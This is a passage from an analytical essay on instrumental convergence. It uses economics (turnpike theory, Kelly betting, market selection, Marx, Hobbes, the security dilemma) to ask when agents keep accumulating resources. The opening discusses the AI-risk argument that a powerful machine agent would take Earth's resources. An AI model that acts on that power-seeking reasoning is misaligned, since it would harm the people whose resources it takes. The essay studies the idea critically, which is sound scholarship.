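The model is useful because it shows what someone would have to argue to reject its conclusion. Some writers have suggested that a powerful machine would leave people alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take from both places, so one would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, because each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. They argue similarly that a powerful agent would prefer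 trade to force only while trade gained it more.

That reply depends on facts that aren't in the theorems. By definition, a cheap lunch leaves the agent with no lasting loss. Whether taking resources from people would be one depends on how well they could resist and what else the agent would lose by fighting them.

### Letting a stock grow

In the examples of uncertainty, such as the factory, waiting helped only if the agent would learn something. If a stock grows by itself, waiting can help even when there is nothing to learn. At 10% growth per period, 1 unit becomes 1.1 after one period and 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, after twenty. An agent that wants as much of something as possible, and doesn't care when it gets it, should therefore let the stock grow before spending it.

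The agent might also lose everything while it waits. If the chance of total loss is *q* in each period, the expected stock after *n* periods is

(1.1 × (1 − *q*))ⁿ

This grows only if *q* is below 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

| Chance of total loss per period | Chance that the stock survives 20 periods | Expected stock after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2% | 67% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 36% | 2.4 |
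| 9.1% | 15% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.8 |

An agent should go by its expected stock only if twice as many resources are worth exactly twice as much to it. With a 5% risk of losing everything each period, waiting 20 periods more than doubles the expected stock but leaves the agent with nothing 64% of the time. An agent whose project needs just 1 unit should start at once. If the project needs 2 units, the agent should wait eight periods and then start. Its stock has a 66% chance of surviving that long, and if it does, it will have more than doubled and the project can succeed.

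### Different destinations, the same road

Growth can make agents with different goals behave alike for a long time. In a 1958 book, Paul Samuelson and two other economists compared planning economic growth to a car journey. The best route between two nearby towns may use only minor roads, but on a long journey it is worth joining a fast turnpike, even if that adds a few miles at either end. They concluded that a planner should for a time hold whatever mix of capital grows fastest, "even if it is not the desired one" (quoted in Trélat and Zuazua, 2025, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*).

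Suppose one agent wants to end up with ships, another with cathedrals and a third with telescopes. Each starts with 1 unit of what it wants, and this stock grows by 4% per period. A stock of machine tools grows by 10% per period, but an agent loses 10% of its stock each time it converts to or from machine tools.

| Periods available | Final stock if the agent never converts | Final stock if it converts to machine tools and back |
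|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 2.19 | 5.45 |

With three periods or fewer, the agents should stick to their own goods. With 20 periods, all three should hold machine tools until it is time to convert them back, so an observer who saw only their stocks in the middle periods couldn't tell which goods each agent wanted.

McKenzie (1976) proved theorems of this kind in *Turnpike Theory* by adding up the value that a path loses whenever it leaves the turnpike. In the example, each period spent outside machine tools reduces the final stock by about 5.5%, while converting both ways reduces it by 19% in total. A plan that spends four or more periods outside machine tools therefore does worse than converting to them immediately and holding them until the end. This limit is the same whether the agent has 20 periods or 2,000.

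McKenzie's growth model allows conditions to change over time but leaves out uncertainty. Keeler had already studied changing production possibilities in *A Twisted Turnpike* (1970) and found that, under some conditions, the prices associated with different efficient paths still draw together.

*Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009) explains that McKenzie distinguished three ways in which paths can come together. Paths with different starting stocks can converge late. Paths with the same starting stock but different final stocks can run close together early. Paths that differ at both ends can share a middle stretch, which was Samuelson's original idea. The second pattern is especially similar to instrumental convergence, because agents that start in the same position make similar choices at first, whatever they want to have at the end.

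A turnpike doesn't have to involve growth. Khan and Piazza study a planner who manages a forest over a long period and has to leave it in a specified state, which may be the state it started in. For most of that time, the best plan keeps the forest close to the mix of tree ages that gives the largest sustainable harvest. So an agent that has to return something unchanged may still rearrange it in the meantime.

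Turnpike theorems cover agents that differ in where they start or want to end up, but they don't imply that agents with different preferences about the journey will follow the same path. In the basic version that Trélat and Zuazua present, an agent incurs a penalty at every moment for being away from some ideal state. Over a long period, its best plan is to move to a particular steady state, stay close to it and leave shortly before the end. That steady state depends on the penalty but not on the starting or final point, so an agent that wants to live quietly throughout and one that wants to be busy throughout would stay near different states. The argument that agents will share a period of accumulation is therefore strongest for those that care only about a distant result.

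### What stops accumulation

An agent has less reason to accumulate resources when it can fully achieve its goal. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* raises this point against Rawls, arguing that if people want primary goods only to carry out a life plan, it seems meaningless for them to want to do more than fulfil the plan. However, it also notes that Rawls saw a life plan as a mosaic, not as something a person either completes or doesn't.

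But a limited goal only weakens the motive to gather resources, because spare resources can still make success more certain, as with Bostrom's 32 paperclips. In another of his examples, an agent that cares only about its home planet uses resources from elsewhere to work out how to run the planet better and to defend it more strongly. Suppose an agent needs one working machine, and each copy it builds has an independent 90% chance of working. Two copies give it a 99% chance of success, three give 99.9% and four give 99.99%. If building each copy also carries a 0.1% risk of wrecking the whole project, the fourth isn't worth building, because it raises the chance of a working machine by only 0.09 percentage points.

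Falling returns also limit accumulation. Each extra unit may be less useful to an agent than the last. If four times the resources are only twice as useful, the highest risk of loss worth accepting for 10% growth drops from 9.1% to 4.7% per period. The stock's percentage growth may also fall as it gets larger. If the stock gains a fixed 0.1 units per period instead of 10%, and the risk of total loss is 2% per period, the agent should stop waiting once it has about 4.9 units. Without any risk or impatience, it would have a reason to keep waiting, however slow the growth. Even Bostrom's space probes face falling returns. They can't travel faster than light, so the volume they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and its percentage growth keeps falling.

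Impatience discourages waiting much as a risk of loss does. An agent with a discount factor of γ gains from waiting for 10% growth only if 1.1γ is more than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.91. The two effects combine, so an agent with γ = 0.95 should let a safe stock grow but spend it at once if there is a 5% risk of losing it.

Impatience can therefore remove the motive for slow investments. But an agent that cares only about the present still has a reason to take anything it can use immediately. Bostrom adds that discounting the future doesn't set a date after which expansion stops being worthwhile. A probe launched in 100 million years has little value today, but the resources it will use also count for little today, because discounting shrinks both by the same factor. Whether the probe is worthwhile depends on the delay between using those resources and benefiting from it.

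An agent with an urgent task has reason to gather resources first only if they save more time than they take to get. Gallow's agent, sent for milk as soon as possible, may have a reason to get a tool first. If walking to the shop and back takes 20 minutes, while borrowing a bicycle takes 5 and cycling takes 8, the bicycle gets the milk back 7 minutes sooner. Spending an hour getting a van would only delay it.

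Keeping a stock can also use up resources. Menger listed durability and the cost of storage among the things that determine how long a good stays easy to sell, which is one reason people hold metal rather than fruit. If storage uses up 3% of the stock per period, growth of 10% falls to 7%, and the highest acceptable risk of loss falls to 6.5%. Storage that uses up a fixed share of the stock makes waiting less attractive, and removes the motive to wait if that share exceeds the stock's growth rate. If the share rises as the stock gets larger, for example because a bigger hoard attracts more thieves, this limits how large the stock can grow. If protection uses up 1% of a 1-unit stock, 2% of a 2-unit stock, and so on, it consumes all of the 10% growth at 10 units.

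Some resources are also dangerous to their owner. Bostrom suggests that a world government might decide not to develop technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they had other good uses. But an agent may also need more resources to protect what it already owns, as in Bostrom's examples of backups and perimeter defences. So the need for defence can limit accumulation or encourage it, depending on who else wants the resources and how strong they are.

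## How competition forces firms and states to accumulate

An agent that already has enough for all its plans may still need more if a neighbour could take what it has. Thomas Hobbes built a political theory on this problem in *Leviathan* (1651). He defined power as a person's present means of getting some future apparent good, so it includes money and friends as well as strength. He found in everyone "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He thought greed was only part of the cause, because some people would be content with moderate power but can't be sure of keeping even that unless they acquire more.

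Hobbes gives the argument in a later chapter:

1. People are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help.
2. They therefore have similar hopes of getting what they want, and two people who want something that only one can have become enemies.
3. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to join forces and take it.
4. The most reasonable defence is to strike first, and to go on mastering others until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a danger.
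5. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than safety requires. People who would gladly live "within modest bounds" can't hold out for long against them by defence alone, so they have to expand as well.

The last step requires only a few conquerors, as long as nobody can tell who they are. Suppose a farmer has a harvest worth 10, and weapons that would fully protect it cost 2. If he is unarmed and his neighbour is a conqueror, he loses the harvest. He should therefore buy the weapons if the chance that his neighbour is a conqueror is above one in five, even if he wants nothing from anyone. His neighbours then see that he is armed and have to make the same calculation about him.

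Hobbes's remedy was a common power, a ruler strong enough to keep everyone in awe. He thought that a desire for ease and a fear of death would lead people to obey such a ruler. He pointed out that people who live under a government still lock their doors, but they don't have to conquer their neighbors to be safe. Kings have no ruler above them, and he compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. On this account, people and states accumulate endlessly because no one guarantees that they can keep what they have, and accumulation should weaken wherever someone can guarantee it.

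### Why a firm may have to reinvest

Firms usually have a government above them that stops them from seizing each other's factories, but they can still take each other's customers. Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that this competition is enough to keep them accumulating.

Marx began with two ways of using money. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes exchanges a commodity for money and the money for another commodity, which Marx wrote as C–M–C. The process ends when the peasant has the clothes. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 exchanges money for a commodity and the commodity for more money, or M–C–M′. The trade would be pointless if it brought back only £100, so its purpose must be the extra £10. But £110 is also a sum of money, and the merchant has the same reason to increase it as he had to increase the £100, so Marx concluded that this process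 has no limit.

So far, the merchant only wants more money, and he could retire with his £110 and buy clothes. Marx's claim about competition explains why an owner might not feel free to stop. He wrote that production requires larger and larger outlays, and that competition compels each capitalist to "keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it". He therefore saw the capitalist's passion for wealth as the effect of a social mechanism, rather than a personal quirk like the miser's.

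Suppose several mills make cloth for £1.00 a yard and sell it for £1.10. New looms then cut the cost to 80p, including the cost of the looms. As more mills install them, the price falls to 88p. An owner who was happy with a profit of 10p a yard now loses 12p a yard unless he buys the looms too. If he buys them, he earns 8p a yard, less than before anyone invested.

Marx's history of Manchester suggests that the pressure to accumulate leaves some room for choice. He quotes a Dr Aikin, who wrote in 1795 that its early manufacturers lived very plainly. In the early eighteenth century, neighbours talked about a manufacturer who gave his guests a pint of foreign wine. By the end of the century, manufacturers were spending freely on luxuries. Marx thought that some of this display had become necessary for business, because it showed wealth and so helped them get credit. But he also thought that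 their spending could grow along with their capital, without one necessarily limiting the other.

A firm can also fall behind a competitor without failing. Suppose two firms start at the same size and both earn 8% a year. The first reinvests everything, while the second pays half its profits to its owner. After 50 years, the first firm is 47 times its original size and the second is 7 times, so the second firm's share of their combined capital has fallen from 50% to 13%. Its owner is still much richer than at the start and has drawn an income throughout. Competition forces this owner to reinvest more only if the larger firm can use its size to undercut the smaller one, as the mills with new looms did.

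### Survivors that never aimed to survive

The economist Armen Alchian showed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) how firms could also come to look like eager accumulators without any owner wanting growth or responding to pressure. He objected to economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profit, because maximising profit is no guide to action when the future is uncertain. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of loss, neither is the profit-maximising plan, since either could turn out better.

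According to Alchian, the market rewards profit actually made, whatever the reasons behind it. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that travellers will soon be moving only there, because the others will run out of petrol. Those who keep going were lucky, though we might call them wise. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will appear to move too, although nobody has changed route.

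The same reasoning applies to a practice such as replacing workers with machines. Suppose wages rise and no employer changes the size of his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive. The surviving firms therefore use fewer workers per machine on average, just as if employers had responded to the higher wages. Likewise, if reinvesting profits helps firms survive, the survivors will reinvest more on average. An observer who saw them all reinvesting might conclude that their owners shared an instrumental goal, even if none of them had it.

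A firm can survive for a long time through luck rather than skilful management. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand. We therefore cannot judge a firm's managers by the fact that it has lasted a century unless we know how many similar firms started out with it. Alchian did not think that real firms act at random, and he noted that they copy whatever seems to have worked for others.

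Edith Penrose objected that selection of this kind requires competition, and asked what produces competition if not entrepreneurs' desire for profit. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian replied that she had confused the profits people intend to make with the profits they actually make. He is right that realized profits decide which firms survive, but Penrose's question still matters for how hard firms have to work to survive. Alchian himself compared the market to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. If no firm in an industry reinvests much, selection alone won't force any of them to reinvest more.

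Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. A business that behaves as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand, Friedman argued, while others will lose resources, so economists can reasonably assume that firms maximise. Alchian had claimed only that the relatively better firms survive, a difference that *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* emphasises. Sidney Winter asked in 1964 what would have to be true for Friedman to be right, a question to which Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, returned. The argument needs at least the following:

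- Some firms must already be maximising, because selection can't favour behaviour that nobody has tried.
- Firms must go on doing whatever made them successful.
- Successful firms must grow, which they won't do if their owners spend all the profits.
- The most profitable way of running a firm must stay the most profitable as the market changes.

The third condition means that Friedman's argument already assumes some accumulation. Profitable methods spread because the firms that use them reinvest. An excellent baker who spends all the profit on holidays may stay in business for decades without taking a customer from a mediocre chain that opens a new shop each year.

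A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will eventually go bankrupt. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes this result, which is due to Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will ruin it. How long it lasts depends on the size of the reserve. If one year in ten is bad and the firm can survive one bad year but not two in a row, it will last 110 years on average. If it takes five bad years in a row to ruin the firm, it will last more than 100,000 years on average.

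The last condition can fail too. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied an economy in which firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Under reasonable assumptions, firms that maximise profit drive out those that don't. But as firms grow, they change the prices that made them profitable, so a different firm may do best next year. The economy can then cycle instead of settling down, and it may waste resources forever even though only profit-maximisers survive.

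### How boldly a survivor should bet

A firm or investor that always takes the gamble with the highest average return can still lose everything. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, J. L. Kelly (1956) worked out how much a gambler should bet to make his money grow as fast as possible over many rounds. Suppose each bet pays even money and the gambler wins with probability *p*. If he bets a fraction *f* of his wealth each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. Over many rounds, his wealth grows at an average logarithmic rate of

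g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. A gambler who wins 60% of the time should therefore bet 20% of his wealth. The table shows how a starting stake of 1 changes over 100 rounds. The typical result is the stake after exactly 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Share of wealth bet | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
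|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 39% | about 0 | about 1 | 1,800 |
| 50% | −3.3% | 0.03 | 13,800 |
| 100% | total loss | 0 | 83 million |

Someone who bets half his wealth turns £100 into £150 if he wins, then £75 if he loses the next bet, so he needs far more wins than losses to stay level. The average result across many such gamblers is excellent only because a tiny number are very lucky and end up enormously rich. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) gives the general rule that a gambler who bets more than a critical fraction of his wealth, here about 39%, is sure to be ruined eventually, even though the odds favour him. Even the best fraction, here 20%, brings frightening losses along the way, and many investors prefer to bet less. A gambler who halves his bet to 10% keeps about three quarters of the growth.

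Kelly was studying communication, and he found that the growth rate measures information. Suppose the gambler bets on a fair coin and gets a tip about each toss that is right 60% of the time. Each tip carries 0.029 bits of information, and his wealth can grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.029 per round, doubling about every 34 rounds.

Most people don't work this out for themselves. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) describes an experiment in which 61 finance students and young investment professionals bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Only five said they had heard of Kelly's rule. They bet 15% of their money on average. That was sensibly cautious because the experiment capped their winnings, but they varied their bets so wildly that 28% of them went bust. Two thirds bet on tails at least once. If investors like these competed for long enough, the survivors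 would be much better at sizing bets than the original group, even if nobody learned anything.

For a while, though, the boldest competitors can do best. If a million people bet everything on each round, only about 37 will have any money left after 20 rounds. Each will have turned £1 into about £1 million, and together they will hold about 17 times as much as a million people who bet 20% each time. Alchian noted that in a very uncertain world, profits may go to the bold and lucky rather than to the careful. An observer who studied only the richest people at that point would conclude that risking everything is the way to succeed. By round 30, probably nobody who bet everything each time would have any money left.

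### What markets select for

In a market, the odds depend on what everyone else is betting. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and two traders divide their savings each day between an asset that pays if it rains and one that pays if it doesn't. The first trader puts 60% on rain. The second is overconfident and puts 80% on rain. Both pay the same prices, so the first trader's wealth relative to the second's changes as follows:

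- on a rainy day it is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times what it was
- on a dry day it is 0.4/0.2 = 2 times what it was

The overconfident trader's share of the wealth rises on most days, but the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the overconfident trader's typically grows by a factor of 0.75^0.6 × 2^0.4 ≈ 1.11 per day. If they start with equal wealth, the overconfident trader typically has about 0.5% of their combined wealth after 50 days.

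This assumes both traders save the same share of their wealth. If the accurate trader saves 80% each day and the overconfident one saves 95%, the accurate trader instead falls behind by about 6.5% a day. In a 1992 paper summarised in their later survey, Blume and Easley proved that a trader who saves at least as much as anyone else and divides savings according to the true probabilities will eventually own everything. Such a trader behaves as if every doubling of consumption were equally valuable, the same attitude that leads a gambler to follow Kelly's rule.

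Rational traders with other attitudes to risk can lose to irrational ones. For example, someone who knows that the chance of rain is 60% might still put half their money on each asset out of caution. A rival who wrongly thinks the chance is 65%, and puts 65% of their money on rain, will gain on the cautious trader by about 1.5% a day on average. Because this kind of market favours traders whose wealth grows fastest, it can eliminate people who judge the odds correctly but have other goals.

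Later work found that caution stops mattering if traders also choose how much to save and markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy a claim on every possible event. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient traders who choose their own savings, those who predict accurately end up the most prosperous. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any allocation in which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

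We can see why from the condition that such an allocation has to satisfy. For two traders A and B, the ratio

(γ_Aᵗ × P_A × u′_A) / (γ_Bᵗ × P_B × u′_B)

has to stay constant over time. Here γ is a trader's discount factor, *t* is the number of days so far, P is the probability that the trader gave in advance to everything that has happened up to then, and u′ is the value to the trader of a little more consumption today. Suppose A is the accurate trader, B is the overconfident one and they are equally patient. P_A/P_B typically grows by 11% a day, so u′_A/u′_B has to shrink to match. There is only so much for A to consume, which keeps u′_A from falling to zero. Extra consumption must therefore become more and more valuable to B, which happens only if B's consumption shrinks towards nothing. Their attitudes to risk affect how quickly this happens but not who disappears.

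Patience still matters, because an accurate trader needs a γ above about 0.86 to beat an overconfident trader with a γ of 0.95. Among traders who predict equally well, the most patient one ends up with everything, so the market selects for accumulation. The traders who disappear may not have made a mistake, since an impatient trader chooses to consume more early on and less later.

These results have limits. Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem by Blume and Easley that stated a condition for a trader to lose all wealth when traders learn and differ in patience. In another paper, Massari showed that attitudes to risk matter again in a large economy, where survival concerns groups of traders rather than individuals.

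Selection can also fail when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's cases, some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Accurate traders see that it is a poor investment, so they consume more now. This is their best choice, but they save less than the optimists and eventually vanish. Real markets don't offer a claim on every possible event, so there is little reason to assume that the richest people in them are the best forecasters. The evidence that markets select for saving is stronger, because this selection operates in both complete and incomplete markets.

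### States without a common power

States face the problem Hobbes described for kings. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how this problem can lead states to arm even if none of them wants to attack. Many steps a state takes to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours arm in response, and all the states may end up poorer and no safer. Jervis called this the security dilemma, a term John Herz had introduced in 1950.

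Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and asked how much a state has to spend to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces able to attack. Suppose each of two states wants 10 units of arms for its own purposes, plus *k* units for every unit the other has. If *k* is below 1, both stop arming at 10/(1 − *k*) units.

| Arms needed to offset one unit of the rival's (*k*) | Level at which both states stop |
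|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1.1 | Never |

A small change in military technology, or in beliefs about it, can therefore turn a limited build-up into one that ends only when a state runs out of money. Jervis also asked whether a state can tell its neighbours' defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, so a state that builds one protects itself without frightening its neighbours. If such weapons are available and defence has the advantage, states that want peace can safely stay within modest bounds. Hobbes's fifth step then fails, because a state can survive by standing on its defence.

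Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer disagreed about how much power a state should want. Both started from anarchy, by which they meant only that no government stands above states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz compared states to firms in a market. Firms that can't compete go bankrupt, and states that neglect their safety suffer for it, so other states learn to copy whatever works. But he thought states care first about keeping their position, rather than gaining all the power they can. In his view, a state that grows too strong frightens the others, and they combine against it or build up their own forces. Political scientists call this balancing, and Waltz argued that a sensible state stops seeking more power before it provokes it.

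In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer argued that states can never be certain of one another's intentions or know how much power they will need tomorrow, so the safest position is to be so strong that nobody dares to attack. Great powers therefore look for chances to gain power at their rivals' expense, though they hold back when they would lose too much by trying. Mearsheimer also thought that threatened states are often slow to balance against a rival, since each would rather leave the fighting to someone else. He argued that the most a state can realistically hope for is to dominate its own region, because oceans make it so hard to conquer distant land.

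Much of this dispute is about how likely rivals are to combine against a state that expands. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of surviving the century if it doesn't expand. Expansion would raise this to 95% if its rivals did nothing, but lower it to 60% if they combined against it. The state should expand only if the chance that they will combine is below 43%. Waltz in effect expects a higher chance than this, and Mearsheimer a lower one.

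In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson used five centuries of great-power alliances to test whether states do combine in this way. States in Europe often formed alliances against the strongest land power, but much less often against the leading sea power in the wider world. Alliances against the sea power were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated. Levy and Thompson argue that states treat the two differently because large armies threaten to take their territory, while sea powers care more about access to markets.

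This supports Waltz on land power. A state that built up an army big enough to conquer its neighbours could expect resistance, but one that built up ships and trade often could not. Outside Europe, balancing looks less reliable even on land. William Wohlforth and colleagues, in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), studied eight cases covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency for states to keep one another in check. In China, for example, Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

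The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that the need to pay for war explains much of how European states came to exist, and summed this up in 1975 as "War made the state, and the state made war." In Tilly's account, a ruler who wanted to defeat rivals needed money for soldiers. To raise it, the ruler had to count people and their property, collect taxes, borrow from merchants and bargain with subjects who could refuse to pay. The officials who did this work remained after the war and made the next one easier to fund. Rulers who failed lost their territory to those who succeeded. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

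Like Alchian's firms, these rulers did not need to aim at the result. Most wanted to win the next war and built tax offices because they had to. But selection was far harsher than in most markets, because the winners took over the losers' land and people. In Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth's model in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), the threat of war encourages rulers to build a stronger state only if money helps to win wars. If it doesn't, investment in tax collection mainly benefits a future conqueror, so the threat of war discourages it.

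### Having enough and having more than a rival

A resource can be valuable for what it does regardless of what others have, or because a rival has less of it. We can usually tell which by imagining that everyone's supply doubles. Twice as much food for every household would help the hungry ones, but twice as many tanks for every army would make no country safer. Many resources are valuable in both ways. Money buys medicine, which works the same however much money other people have, but it also buys houses at auction, where the result depends on who can pay more.

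This difference helps explain when accumulation stops. An agent that needs one working machine has little use for a fifth, but a state that needs a larger army than its neighbour has no such limit, because it needs more soldiers whenever the neighbour recruits.

A firm may even reduce its own profit if this hurts its rivals more. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* uses this possibility to argue that Friedman's claim is not generally true. Suppose two large firms each make a profit of 10. One cuts its prices, which reduces its own profit to 8 and its rival's to 5. The first firm is no longer maximising profit, but if the more profitable firm is more likely to survive, its chances have improved relative to its rival's. The argument applies only to firms with market power. A small wheat farmer can't hurt other farmers by selling cheaply, because there are too many of them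 for one farmer's prices to affect.

Competition for relative advantage doesn't have to be endless, however. In a standard model associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, two rivals spend money to win a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one spends *x* and the other *y*, the first can expect

100x/(x + y) − x

Each does best by spending 25 when the other also spends 25. Each then has an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 25. If neither spent anything, their chances would be the same and each would have an expected gain of 50. With more rivals, each spends less but more of the prize is wasted, with five rivals spending 80 in total and ten spending 90. Total spending never exceeds the prize, so this kind of rivalry produces unlimited accumulation only if the prize keeps growing or losing means destruction.

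The two rivals could save money by agreeing to spend only 5 each, which would give each a net gain of 45. But if one keeps the agreement, the other can spend about 17 and expect a net gain of about 60. Each therefore has a reason to break the agreement and to expect the other to break it. Two firms can sometimes sign a contract that a court will enforce, if competition law allows it. Two states must be able to detect each other's cheating before it becomes dangerous.

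## Whether an economy itself behaves like an agent

Two states can build up arms that neither wanted, and mill owners can install new looms that reduce profits for all of them. Because no one aimed at these results, some writers have suggested that the system has aims of its own. If it does, the argument about resource-seeking agents would apply directly to markets and systems of states. Otherwise, those systems accumulate for other reasons, and changing anyone's goals may do little to stop the accumulation.

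### Capitalism as an artificial intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land put the idea in its strongest form in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He told a conference that this identity was the one question behind twenty years of work. "Teleological" means relating to ends, so the claim is that capitalism and artificial intelligence are moving toward the same end and are fundamentally the same process.

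The main evidence in the short talk is that researchers on intelligent machines and defenders of free markets keep returning to the same idea, that order can arise among many simple parts with nobody in charge. Land asked whether it still made sense to treat the two subjects separately. The resemblance is real but proves little, because the same equations can describe very different things, such as the spread of a disease and the spread of a rumour.

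Land's wider work contains a better argument based on feedback. Firms invest in machines, the machines raise profits, and the profits pay for better machines. Land calls this kind of goal-directedness "teleoplexy". *Trying to explain teleoplexy and retrocausality* presents the term as meaning that a system can have a goal without having a mind if its own feedback keeps pushing it towards some state. On this view, capitalism moves towards more capable machinery whatever the people in it intend.

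*Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* asks what kind of claim it is to equate capitalism with artificial intelligence. Land seems to treat the two terms as names for one thing. In that case, no observation could count against the claim, and it wouldn't help anyone predict what an economy will do. If it is a claim about the world, it needs evidence. In *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, Tyler objects that Land's vocabulary also hides labour, law, colonial violence and class conflict. These omissions matter for prediction too, because people can pass a law that makes a profitable investment worthless.

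### What makes a group an agent

We can test such claims against List and Pettit's definition of an agent. They argue in *Group agency* that some groups really are agents, over and above their members. As List restates their view in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, an agent has beliefs about its surroundings, goals for them, and a capacity to act on those goals in line with its beliefs. A group can meet these conditions through its procedures, without being conscious. List counts companies, courts and especially states as candidates, but not the people who happen to be in Times Square.

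Suppose a firm's policy is to build a factory if demand will grow and the bank will lend, and not otherwise. Its three directors disagree.

| | Will demand grow? | Will the bank lend? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers contradict the firm's policy. The board could act consistently by voting on the first two questions and working out the third from the results, but the firm would then build a factory that only one director wants. List uses an example with this structure to show that a group agent's beliefs can't always match those of most of its members.

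A firm with such procedures can also work out what it needs to reach its goals. For example, it can forecast that it will need copper in five years and buy a mine today. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments therefore apply to it much as they apply to a person.

A market has something like beliefs as well. In the Iowa prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a particular candidate wins an American election. If a contract sells for 60 cents, we can read the price as a 60% chance that the candidate will win. Trading can also make these beliefs consistent. If a bet on the candidate cost 60 cents and a bet against cost 30, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1, and such purchases would push the prices up until they added up to $1. But the price only summarises what traders were willing to pay. Individual traders act on it, and no procedure turns it into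 a decision by the market.

List's definition is loose enough to include a thermostat, which one might describe as having beliefs and goals about temperature. A market in which shortages raise prices could perhaps qualify in the same way, and the feedback Land describes may require no more than that. But instrumental convergence depends on an agent working out that something, such as a store of fuel, will be useful later, and feedback alone doesn't do that.

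A market can respond to shortages without anyone planning to prevent them. Suppose a sack of onions sells for £20 minus £1 for every tonne on the market, and farmers grow one tonne for every pound that a sack fetched last year. If they grow 10 tonnes, the price is £10, so they grow 10 tonnes again every year. But if a bad harvest yields only 8 tonnes, the price rises to £12, so farmers grow 12 tonnes the next year. The price then falls to £8, so they grow 8 tonnes, and the shortage returns every other year. A planner who ran all the farms and wanted a steady supply would notice the pattern and grow 10 tonnes. Real markets can also prepare for shortages, but only because people and firms in them look ahead, as when farmers notice such patterns or merchants store goods to sell in lean years.

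### Concentration that nobody seeks

A market can concentrate wealth even if nobody in it is trying to get rich. The simplest demonstration is the yard-sale model, which *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) traces to a 2002 proposal by Chakraborti. In the model, two people toss a fair coin, and the winner takes a fixed share of the poorer one's wealth. The transfer represents small pricing errors, such as a second-hand table selling for slightly more or less than it is worth.

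Suppose the share is 20% and two people start with £100 each. After one toss they have £120 and £80, so the next toss is for £16. If the loser wins it, she has £96 (£100 × 0.8 × 1.2), and if she loses again, she has £64. On average, nobody gains or loses on any toss. Yet *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) proves that, with probability 1, the wealth ends up with one person.

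*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that this happens because the stakes shrink as a person gets poorer, which makes it hard to recover. Someone with £1 who plays against someone with £199 wins or loses only 20p on the first toss, and would need 26 wins in a row to draw level. Since the tosses are fair, the poorer player's chance of ever drawing level is at most 1 in 100.

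Under Kelly's rule for gamblers, the best share of one's wealth to bet on a fair coin is zero. When a person with £1 keeps betting 20% of her wealth against someone with £199, the richer person is betting only 0.1% of his. After 100 such tosses against much richer people, a player typically has 13% of her starting wealth.

The eventual winner does not need to be greedy, skilled or farsighted. If 1,000 people start out equal, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up with everything.

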